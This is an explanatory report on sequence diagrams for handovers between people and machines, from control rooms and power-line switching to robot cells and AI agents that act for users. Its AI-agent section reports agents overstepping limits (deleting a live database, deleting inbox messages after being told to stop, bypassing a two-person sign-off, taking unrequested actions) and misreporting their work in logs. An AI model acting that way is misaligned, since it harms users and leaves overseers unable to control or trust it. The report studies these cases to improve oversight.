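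A diagram of a control room needs a separate lane for the displays, because operators usually can't see the equipment. Suppose an operator presses a button to close a valve and a lamp goes out. The arrow to the lamp starts at the control panel if the lamp responds to the command, or at the valve if it responds to a sensor there. Only the sensor confirms that the valve has closed. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a lamp that responded to the command misled operators about a relief valve that had stuck open.

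The review is evidence that engineers used the diagrams in plants, but it reports no results from a plant, so it doesn't show that they made any plant safer.

### Agreeing that a power line is dead

In *Distributed Situation Awareness*, Salmon (2008) followed two maintenance jobs on a British electricity network with 341 substations. Two observers sat with the control room operator while a third accompanied the engineers in the field. Salmon drew networks of the information each person used, not sequence diagrams, but the account describes the order of work in enough detail to sketch a diagram's lanes.

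One job involved a line between two substations, with one party working at each end and another on the overhead line. The engineers had to isolate the equipment (disconnect it from every source of power) and then earth it (connect it to the ground so that it couldn't become live unexpectedly). The control room operator read out the switching instructions one at a time by phone, and the engineer wrote them down and read them back.

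This sketch of the main connectors is an illustration based on Salmon's account.

| From | To | What passes | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | Field engineer | Switching instructions | The engineer may operate the switches |
| Field engineer | Control room | The instructions, read back | The engineer has received them correctly |
| Switch | Field engineer | Sight of the open switch | The circuit is open at this point |
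| Field engineer | Control room | Report that the equipment is isolated and earthed | The control room can update its record |
| Senior engineer | Working party | Permit | Work may begin |

The second and fourth rows are both phone messages from the engineer to the control room, and can be worded almost identically. "Open and lock the switch" is a read-back, while "switch open and locked" is a report. Somebody who mistook the read-back for the report could issue a permit for a live line. On the diagram, the two messages are on opposite sides of the box in which the engineer operates the switch, so an analyst can check that the arrow to the permit starts from the report.

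A line can also be made live from either end. The permit box therefore needs an arrow from each substation, joined by the "and" of Kurke's logic diagrams. With an "or", the overhead party could start work after hearing from only one substation.

The control room may also need more than one lane. National Grid's *National Safety Instruction and Guidance* (2016) distinguishes switching that keeps the network running safely from switching that protects people from it, and assigns a different control role to instruct each. The newer edition, *Operational and Safety Switching* (2025), keeps the distinction in its title and has a separate section on emergencies and faults. An analyst would probably need a separate diagram for emergencies and faults, as Coburn advised for every mode of operation.

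Putting the line back into service requires another set of confirmations. *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)*, from the Washington State public utility Snohomish PUD, alternates steps between the system operator and the field employee, so the written procedure is already close to a two-lane diagram. The employee reports removing their personal grounds, the temporary earth connections that protected them, and confirms that all people and equipment are clear. The operator then orders the switch closed. The employee first checks that it is still open.

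Snohomish PUD's *Substation Switching Procedures* has both the operator and the employee on site check that the circuit breakers have closed. The operator closes the breakers remotely and verifies that each one indicates closed and is carrying load, and then the employee verifies on site that they have closed. Either check could catch a fault that the other missed, because the operator relies on instruments and a data link while the employee is standing beside the equipment. A designer looking for steps to cut might mistake the second check for a duplicate.

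Salmon found that the control room's information was sometimes out of date because engineers worked away from telephones or out of mobile range. The operator then had only their last report and might not know exactly where they were. This did no harm in either job. In the sequence sketched above, a missing report delays the permit but leaves the line dead. An analyst can test for this by deleting each arrow in turn and checking that the work stops in a safe state.

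Salmon also counted the pieces of information that each person used. In the overhead line job, the two main field engineers used 91 and 84, and the control room operator used 67. The operator had a broad picture of all the work, while the engineers needed details of particular locks, fuses and switches. Salmon concluded that designers should give each person the information their own job requires instead of showing everything to everybody. The arrows into a person's lane are a good starting list of that information.

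Salmon credited the good results partly to the strict procedures and frequent communication. This is plausible, but both jobs ended without incident and neither was compared with a looser procedure, so the study can't show which confirmations were necessary.

### Notations for people and robots

Published operator event sequence diagrams of industrial robots are hard to find. Researchers have mostly used other notations.

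*Teaming with industrial cobots* (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, 2022) applies three methods to a cobot (a collaborative robot, which works close to people) that helps a worker drill holes. The robot's arm is on a mobile base that drives itself between tasks, stays locked while the arm picks something up, and follows the worker from hole to hole during drilling. A safety controller can override the other controls and stop the base.

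Their first method maps who controls what, like the control diagrams in STPA. The second is FRAM, the functional method that Grabbe and colleagues tested on overtaking. Even this small task needed 23 functions. The third, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), produced networks of tasks, information and actors. Managing the base's mode had more outgoing links than any other task, so an error about the mode could spread widely.

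These methods are good at finding dependencies, but a sequence diagram would show where the robot's signals might not reach the worker. During drilling, the worker stands with their back to the robot, so a visual connector from a status light on the base wouldn't reach them. A sound or a vibration in the drill handle might work better. The analyst would also need a branch for cases where drilling dust covers the safety sensor.

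Adriaensen and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for deciding which tasks a cobot should do, and that companies often decide case by case. Sequence diagrams could help compare proposals, as they did for airliners, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) developed RoboScene, the closest notation to an operator event sequence diagram. They interviewed 14 people who develop robots in industry and found a need for a standard way to describe human behaviour. RoboScene adapts UML sequence diagrams, with lanes for people, robots, interfaces such as a handheld controller, and the outside world. A person's decision is an arrow that returns to their own lane. The analyst can also give a range of times for a person's response and a deadline for a group of steps.

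In a small example, a drone pilot asks for the battery status. The request goes through the handheld controller to the drone, and the answer comes back the same way. The pilot then takes between a minimum and a maximum time to decide whether the battery is good enough, and the whole exchange has to finish before a deadline.

RoboScene can also use separate diagrams for people in different states. For a search-and-rescue drone, Hendry and colleagues drew one diagram for an ideal crew, one for a tired operator who decides more slowly, and one for an operator under pressure who reacts faster but is more likely to skip tasks. The M40 team wanted similar diagrams for car drivers.

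Software translates RoboScene diagrams into a mathematical language, and a program can then search the possible sequences for one that breaks a rule. One rule required the drone's search to end within 170 time units after the drone began following its flight plan. The first check found a sequence that took longer, because the model of the drone's software had no time limits on its responses. After consulting experts and adding the limits, the researchers found that the rule held for all three versions of the crew.

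Just preparing the diagrams exposed gaps. The drone team had started from a hierarchical task analysis with 121 tasks. One task, setting the point to which the drone should return, matched nothing the drone could do, because that function belonged to the handheld controller. The analysis also lacked times for people's decisions, so a human factors engineer supplied estimates. The proof about the 170 units depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Even a program that checks every path in the model can't detect whether a real operator would do something the model doesn't allow.

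Other notations suit narrower jobs:

- Lestingi and Longoni (2017) used activity diagrams and converted their models into a form for mathematical checking.
- Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, in *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications*, include the operator's behaviour in a mathematical model and search it for hazards.
- RobMoSys, a robotics software project, used a behaviour tree, which breaks a robot's task into branches that software can run directly. If something unexpected happens, the robot moves to a safe position.

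The last of these controls the robot as well as describing its task, which a drawing on paper can't do.

### A shared assembly cell

In this invented example, a robot puts a metal housing in a fixture, a worker fits a bearing into it, and the robot takes the assembly away. The cell has no fence, but a laser scanner monitors the zone around the fixture. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a robot cell needs safeguards but not necessarily a physical barrier. In the diagram, the safety sensor's lane covers both the scanner and the controller that acts on its signals.

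| Line | Worker | Robot | Safety sensor | Status display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal exchange** | | | | |
| 1 | Waits outside the zone | Puts the housing in the fixture | Detects nobody | "Robot working" |
| 2 | Reads the display | Backs away and holds still | Confirms that the robot is still | "Your turn" |
| 3 | Steps in and fits the bearing | Holds still | Detects the worker and blocks movement | "Robot waiting" |
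| 4 | Steps out and presses "done" | Holds still | Detects that the zone is empty | "Robot about to move" |
| 5 | Stays outside | Takes the housing away | Detects nobody | "Robot working" |
| **Early entry** | | | | |
| 6 | Steps in to pick up a dropped bearing | Is bringing the next housing | Detects the worker and orders a stop | "Robot working" |
| 7 | Stands still | Stops and keeps its grip | Keeps the stop in force | "Stopped: person in zone" |
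| **Restart** | | | | |
| 8 | Steps out and looks over the whole zone | Holds still | Detects that the zone is empty | "Check the zone, then reset" |
| 9 | Presses reset | Holds still | Checks the safeguards and lifts the stop | "Ready. Next move: housing to fixture" |
| 10 | Presses start | Moves off slowly after a short delay | Detects nobody | "Robot about to move" |

In the normal exchange, the robot needs two signals at line 4 before it moves. The "done" button shows that the worker has finished, and the sensor shows that the zone is empty. If the robot relied on the sensor alone, it would take away an unfinished part whenever the worker stepped out to fetch a tool. If it relied on the button alone, it could move while the worker was still leaning over the fixture.

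When the worker enters early at line 6, an arrow goes straight from the sensor to the robot. The worker doesn't have to read or press anything, and the display changes only after the robot stops. A design that showed a warning and waited for the worker to step back would make an urgent sequence depend on a slow and unreliable human response.

This stop needs enough distance as well as the right arrow. Let *v*ₕ be the worker's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards the worker, *t*₁ the time before the robot starts to brake and *t*₂ the time it takes to stop. If it brakes evenly, the sensor has to detect the worker at a distance of at least

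*v*ₕ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ*t*₁ + ½*v*ᵣ*t*₂.

If a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.4 seconds, the minimum distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres. A real cell needs an extra margin for measurement errors and the worker's outstretched arm. If the zone begins only half a metre from the robot's path, the robot can hit the worker even though the diagram is correct.

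### Who may restart the robot?

In this cell, the scanner can stop the robot by itself, but the worker has to restart it, using controls placed outside the zone where the worker can see all of it. The scanner's signal that the zone is empty isn't enough to restart the robot, because the scanner might have a blind spot behind the fixture.

Before restarting the robot, the worker needs to know why it stopped, whether the sensor still detects anyone, what the robot is holding, and where it will move first. The pilots of flight 447 got control back without being told the cause. A worker who sees only a red light also lacks this information, and may press reset several times without noticing a problem such as a box left in the zone.

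*Manual reset function*, a clause quoted on an engineers' forum and apparently taken from the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1, requires a stop triggered by a safeguard to remain in force until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person must then confirm this with a separate, deliberate action. The reset must work only if all the safeguards are operating, and must "not initiate motion" by itself. Reset and start are therefore separate steps, and the robot is still stationary at line 9 of the table.

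The current standard for robot cells is ISO 10218-2, published in February 2025 as Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*. It has sections on protective stops, restart interlocks and reset, unexpected start-up, a single point of control, and status indicators. The illustration has a step or a lane for each of these except the single point of control. To add it, the designer would have to ensure that nobody could start the robot from another panel or over a network while the worker was using the controls at the cell.

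A cell can fail to comply even if its diagram covers the right subjects, because the standard also has binding annexes on how reliably safety functions must perform and how far apart people and moving robots must be. A diagram without measurements can't satisfy either. In the European edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), EU law's requirement for starting machines corresponds to the sections on restart and on a single point of control. Countries that adopt this edition have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the new edition changes the rules on restart and reset, so an older sequence may no longer comply.

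It also adds a "normal stop", partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop for ordinary pauses. The cell's diagram should have a separate branch for this stop. A worker who wants to look for a dropped bearing could then pause the robot before stepping in and avoid triggering the protective stop.

The restart sequence in the table is no longer safe with two workers, because one could press reset while the other was crouching in the scanner's blind spot. One remedy, borrowed from the power line procedure, is to give each person their own lane and confirmation, so that the robot can't restart until everyone has reported that they are clear. Having each worker put a personal padlock on the controls would also prevent an early restart, without relying on anyone's memory.

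### Sharing space instead of passing control

The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, it refers instead to collaborative tasks, the parts of a robot's sequence in which the robot and the operator are in the same safeguarded space. The same robot can therefore be performing a collaborative task at line 3 of the table but not at line 5.

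In a car handover, one actor takes over driving from another. In the assembly cell, the worker and the robot take turns using the zone, and each keeps control of their own movements throughout. The connector at line 2 therefore gives the worker permission to enter, and ignoring it only delays production, whereas the car's final message requires the driver to act.

A robot can usually stop where it is and wait, while a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. The cell's designer can therefore make stopping the response to most unexpected events, and the worker can take ten minutes to understand what happened. But long or frequent stops cost money and give people a reason to look for ways around the safeguards.

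Stopping a robot isn't always safe either. If the arm has pinned someone against the fixture, holding still keeps them trapped, so the diagram needs a branch for releasing them, including when the power is off. A robot that loses its grip when it stops could drop a heavy part. For each stop, the analyst should write in the robot's lane what happens to the load and how a trapped person gets free.

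In some cells, the worker and the robot don't take turns. The standard also covers robots that keep moving near people while monitoring the distance between them, robots that limit the force of any contact, and robots that a worker guides by hand. For the first kind, line 6 might read "slows down" instead of "stops", with a second arrow for when the worker comes closer. In hand guiding, the worker and the robot move the same object at the same time, so a row of separate boxes describes the work poorly, as it did for flying. The base of Adriaensen and colleagues' drilling robot also follows the worker around. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover the hazards of a robot arm moving about on a mobile platform, so the robot's designers would have to look elsewhere for rules about who may start the base and when.

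## Interfaces for AI agents that act for a user

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a series of actions for a user. The designer of a robot cell knows in advance every move the robot will make, but an agent chooses many of its actions as it goes. A user who asks an agent to move a flight to another day can't predict which pages it will open, or in what order. But the job will almost certainly involve a login and a payment, so a designer can draw those parts of the sequence beforehand.

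No published study appears to have tested operator event sequence diagrams on AI agents that act for a user. The closest work is *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* by Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025). They draw a swim-lane chart for a person and an AI system, then check each arrow that crosses between the two against a list of possible failures. Their invented example is an aid that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. Its recommendations might change too often or take too long to understand. A controller who can't make sense of them may ignore them all or accept them blindly. However, the aid only gives advice and doesn't act for the controller, and nobody tested it with real controllers.

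### Five questions for each connector

A designer can use the same arrows to write requirements for an interface. Each arrow between the person and the machine raises five questions:

1. What must the interface show?
2. What reply does the system need?
3. How long does it wait?
4. What happens if no reply comes?
5. How can either side take control back?

The four-lane car dialogue left the fourth question unanswered, and the pilots of flight 447 suffered from a poor answer to the first.

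*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented AI agent incidents into 12 kinds of failure. It concludes that what users could know, see, stop and undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the underlying model. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a firm's live database, and the firm's founder learned of it only afterwards. The incident records seldom describe the approval settings in detail, so they can't show which control would have prevented the most harm.

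### Changing a flight

In this invented example, a user booked on a Friday flight wants to fly on Saturday instead. The booking site holds a seat for 15 minutes while the customer pays.

| Line | User | Agent | Interface | Booking site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | | | | |
| 1 | Asks to move the flight to Saturday for at most £80 | Drafts a plan | Shows the plan and the limit | – |
| 2 | Accepts the plan | Opens the site | "Agent in control" | Asks for a password |
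| **Login** | | | | |
| 3 | Takes the browser and signs in | Holds still, with no view of the page | "You are in control" | Accepts the password |
| 4 | Returns the browser | Selects a Saturday flight | "Agent in control" | Holds a seat |
| **Interruption** | | | | |
| 5 | Presses "Pause" and asks for Sunday instead | Stops before its next action | Shows what the agent has done so far | Still holds the Saturday seat |
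| 6 | Confirms the new request | Releases that seat and selects a Sunday flight | "Agent in control" | Holds the new seat and quotes £64 |
| **Payment** | | | | |
| 7 | Checks the change and approves it | Waits | Shows the exact change and price | Still holds the seat |
| 8 | – | Submits the payment | Checks that it matches the approval, then lets it through | Returns an error page |
| **Return of the task** | | | | |
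| 9 | Reads the summary | Finds no confirmation and stops | Shows what is known and what isn't | Still lists the Friday flight |
| 10 | Takes the browser and contacts the airline | Holds still | "You are in control" | Shows the outcome |

The agent gets stuck at line 9 because it can't tell whether the payment went through. Trying again might charge the user twice.

The next table answers the five questions for the four main handovers.

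| Handover | Show | Reply | Wait | If no reply comes | Taking control back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The site's address and why the agent needs access | The user signs in and presses "Return to agent" | Until the login page expires | The agent stops and changes nothing | The user may keep the browser; the agent resumes only when the user returns it |
| Interruption | Finished steps, anything in progress and what the user can still undo | A new instruction, "Resume" or "I'll finish this" | No limit, but with the time left on the seat | The agent stays paused and the seat lapses | The user presses "Resume" to restart the agent |
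| Payment | Old and new flights, price, original limit and anything lost | "Approve", "Change something" or "Cancel" | Until the seat lapses | The agent doesn't pay | The user can pause until the payment leaves |
| Stuck agent | The request, the state of the booking and why the agent stopped | The user takes over, gives an instruction or ends the task | No limit, with a reminder | The agent doesn't try again | The user says what has changed before returning the browser |

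Here the agent never treats silence as approval. If the user doesn't reply, they keep the Friday flight, which is harmless a week ahead but could cost them the whole fare on Thursday night. In that case, the designer might want the agent to text or call the user before the seat lapses.

A designer can read down the interface's lane, as with the display lanes in the car, to get a list of screens and messages:

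- Plan: "Move Friday's flight to Saturday. Spend up to £80. You will approve the payment." Buttons: "Start" and "Edit".
- Control bar, on every screen: "Agent in control" with a "Pause" button, or "You are in control" with "Return to agent".
- Login: "Sign in to the airline's site. The agent can't see this page."
- Paused: "No payment made. The airline is holding a Saturday seat until 14:20."
- Payment: "Replace Friday 18:05 with Sunday 09:40 for £64. The new fare doesn't include your suitcase. You can't reverse this change."
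- Payment under way: "Payment sent. Pausing won't stop it."
- Stuck: "The airline's site showed an error after payment. It still lists your Friday flight. The agent hasn't tried again, because you could pay twice."
- Finished: the new flight details, copied from the airline's confirmation.

The last screen should take its details from the booking site because an agent can misreport what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant who read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart held only two.

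### Interruption and return

Several of these buttons come from studies of real users. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that lets the user edit the agent's plan, pause the agent and take over its browser. After a takeover, the interface displays a notice that the user is in control and a request to tell the agent about any changes.

Twelve people tried it. Half of them thought that approving an item for a shopping cart was unnecessary, but several wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third choice besides approving or rejecting, which is the reason for "Change something" in the illustration. Some also found it hard to return to a running task and work out what the agent had done. (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study appears to be the same one, since the tasks and some quotations match, so the two papers don't independently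 confirm each other.)

In a separate test, the agent could ask a simulated user for help. It completed 51.9% of tasks, compared with 30.3% alone, and asked for help in only 10% of them. But the simulated user had a human-written plan for each task and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The test also used a model from 2024, and today's agents get stuck less often, so the size of the gain is out of date.

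Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). The users stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and to do things the agent couldn't. Some stepped in briefly and then handed control back, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves. An interface with only a "Return to agent" button would suit the first group but annoy the second. Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful.

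*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of agents with simulated users, distinguishes interruptions that revise a request from those that withdraw part of it. Changing Saturday to Sunday is a revision, and dropping the £80 limit would be a withdrawal. The agent should keep the limit when only the day changes, so the interface has to show the whole request again at line 6, not just the new day.

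The designer also has to decide what happens to an action already in progress. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists stopping at once, finishing the current step and rolling back as options. The flight change needs all three, because the agent can stop a search immediately, has to finish a payment and can roll back a seat reservation.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that a stuck agent hand over the conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and an explanation of the failure. The list is sensible, but the conversation should be behind a link, because participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found long records tiring to read, and a user who may have paid twice needs to see the state of the booking first.

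### Do users read what they approve?

The payment screen protects the user only if they read it, and evidence from coding agents is discouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

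An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But the gap is very large. The company also found that users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, which suggests people do engage with requests that are rare and involve a real choice.

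The automatic check hands approval back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A user who hasn't seen a prompt for hours may not realise that they are now responsible for checking actions. A designer should draw a connector for this handover too, with a message explaining why the prompts have returned.

Many users turn approvals off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

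A similar problem occurs in everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40.3%). About a third of these participants approved $12 travel insurance, and about a third approved a $25 lounge pass.

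Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so the agent still asked them about most decisions, and they approved 66.8% of the extras they were asked about. Some participants may have read the prompt and decided that insurance was a good idea, especially as the money wasn't real. Designers would still have a problem, because an agent that keeps offering extras can lead users to spend more than they intended.

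A better screen can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
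| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. It is uncertain whether the summary led to fewer bad approvals than the full log, because the adjusted difference ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer with the summary to 3.8 points more.

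The study also made bad requests far more common than they would be in practice. If two in every 100 requests were bad and people responded as these volunteers did, those shown the short description would stop an average of 0.9 of the two bad requests and block about 8 of the 98 good ones. Those shown the summary would stop 1.5 bad requests and block about 14 good ones. Real users would probably be less suspicious, so they would block fewer requests of both kinds. The extra 17 seconds are easy to justify for a flight change, where the user makes one payment, but they would be much harder to justify for every click.

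### Fixed handovers with unknown steps between them

An analyst can't draw the agent's whole sequence in advance, and even a chart of a fixed procedure can mislead when people depart from it, as on flight 447. But arguably only the handovers need to be set in advance. The agent has to stop before paying, whatever route it takes through the airline's site. The analyst can draw one large box for "finds a suitable flight" and concentrate on the connectors around it.

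In Magentic-UI, the handover from agent to user depends on the kind of action, not on its place in the sequence. The system's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent has to ask before uploading a file but can scroll freely. A click may or may not be irreversible, so a second AI model judges whether the user should approve it.

But the designer has to think of the right kinds. Yan's four categories didn't cover five of the 18 actions, which ran automatically for the people who had set rules. The approval also has to control the action. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from a real inbox and continued after being told to stop. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's Kiro agent had an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a sign-off that required two people.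 In the illustration, the payment therefore passes through the interface, which compares it with what the user approved. If the arrow went straight from the agent to the booking site, the agent could pay without waiting for approval.

A harder problem is that the hidden steps can change what an approval means. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the request looks normal. An agent might also find a Sunday flight for £64 by choosing a fare without luggage. The payment connector is in the right place, but the user also needs to know about the fare choice the agent made inside the large box. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether they had the summary or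 the log.

Showing users a diagram of an agent's steps probably isn't a good way to help them find its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising a finished task, and the flowchart was the worst for finding errors and the least popular. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A later design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each study had only 12 participants, so the rankings are tentative.

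Some checks can also move as the plan changes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating when an agent should ask the user for confirmation, based on the chance that each step is right and the time it takes to check the work, find a mistake and redo the step. In the paper's shopping task, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete all eight without an error about 34% of the time (0.875⁸). If the plan changes, the method treats the remaining steps as a new task and calculates again.

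In a test with 48 people, checking partway through cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Checking partway through saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. If the agent got 99% of steps right, all eight steps would succeed 92% of the time, and checking partway through would help much less.

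The method counts only time, so it might skip a check just before a large payment if the agent is usually right. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. For the flight change, an analyst could mark the payment approval as compulsory on the diagram and let the software decide whether to ask the user earlier if Sunday morning is suitable.
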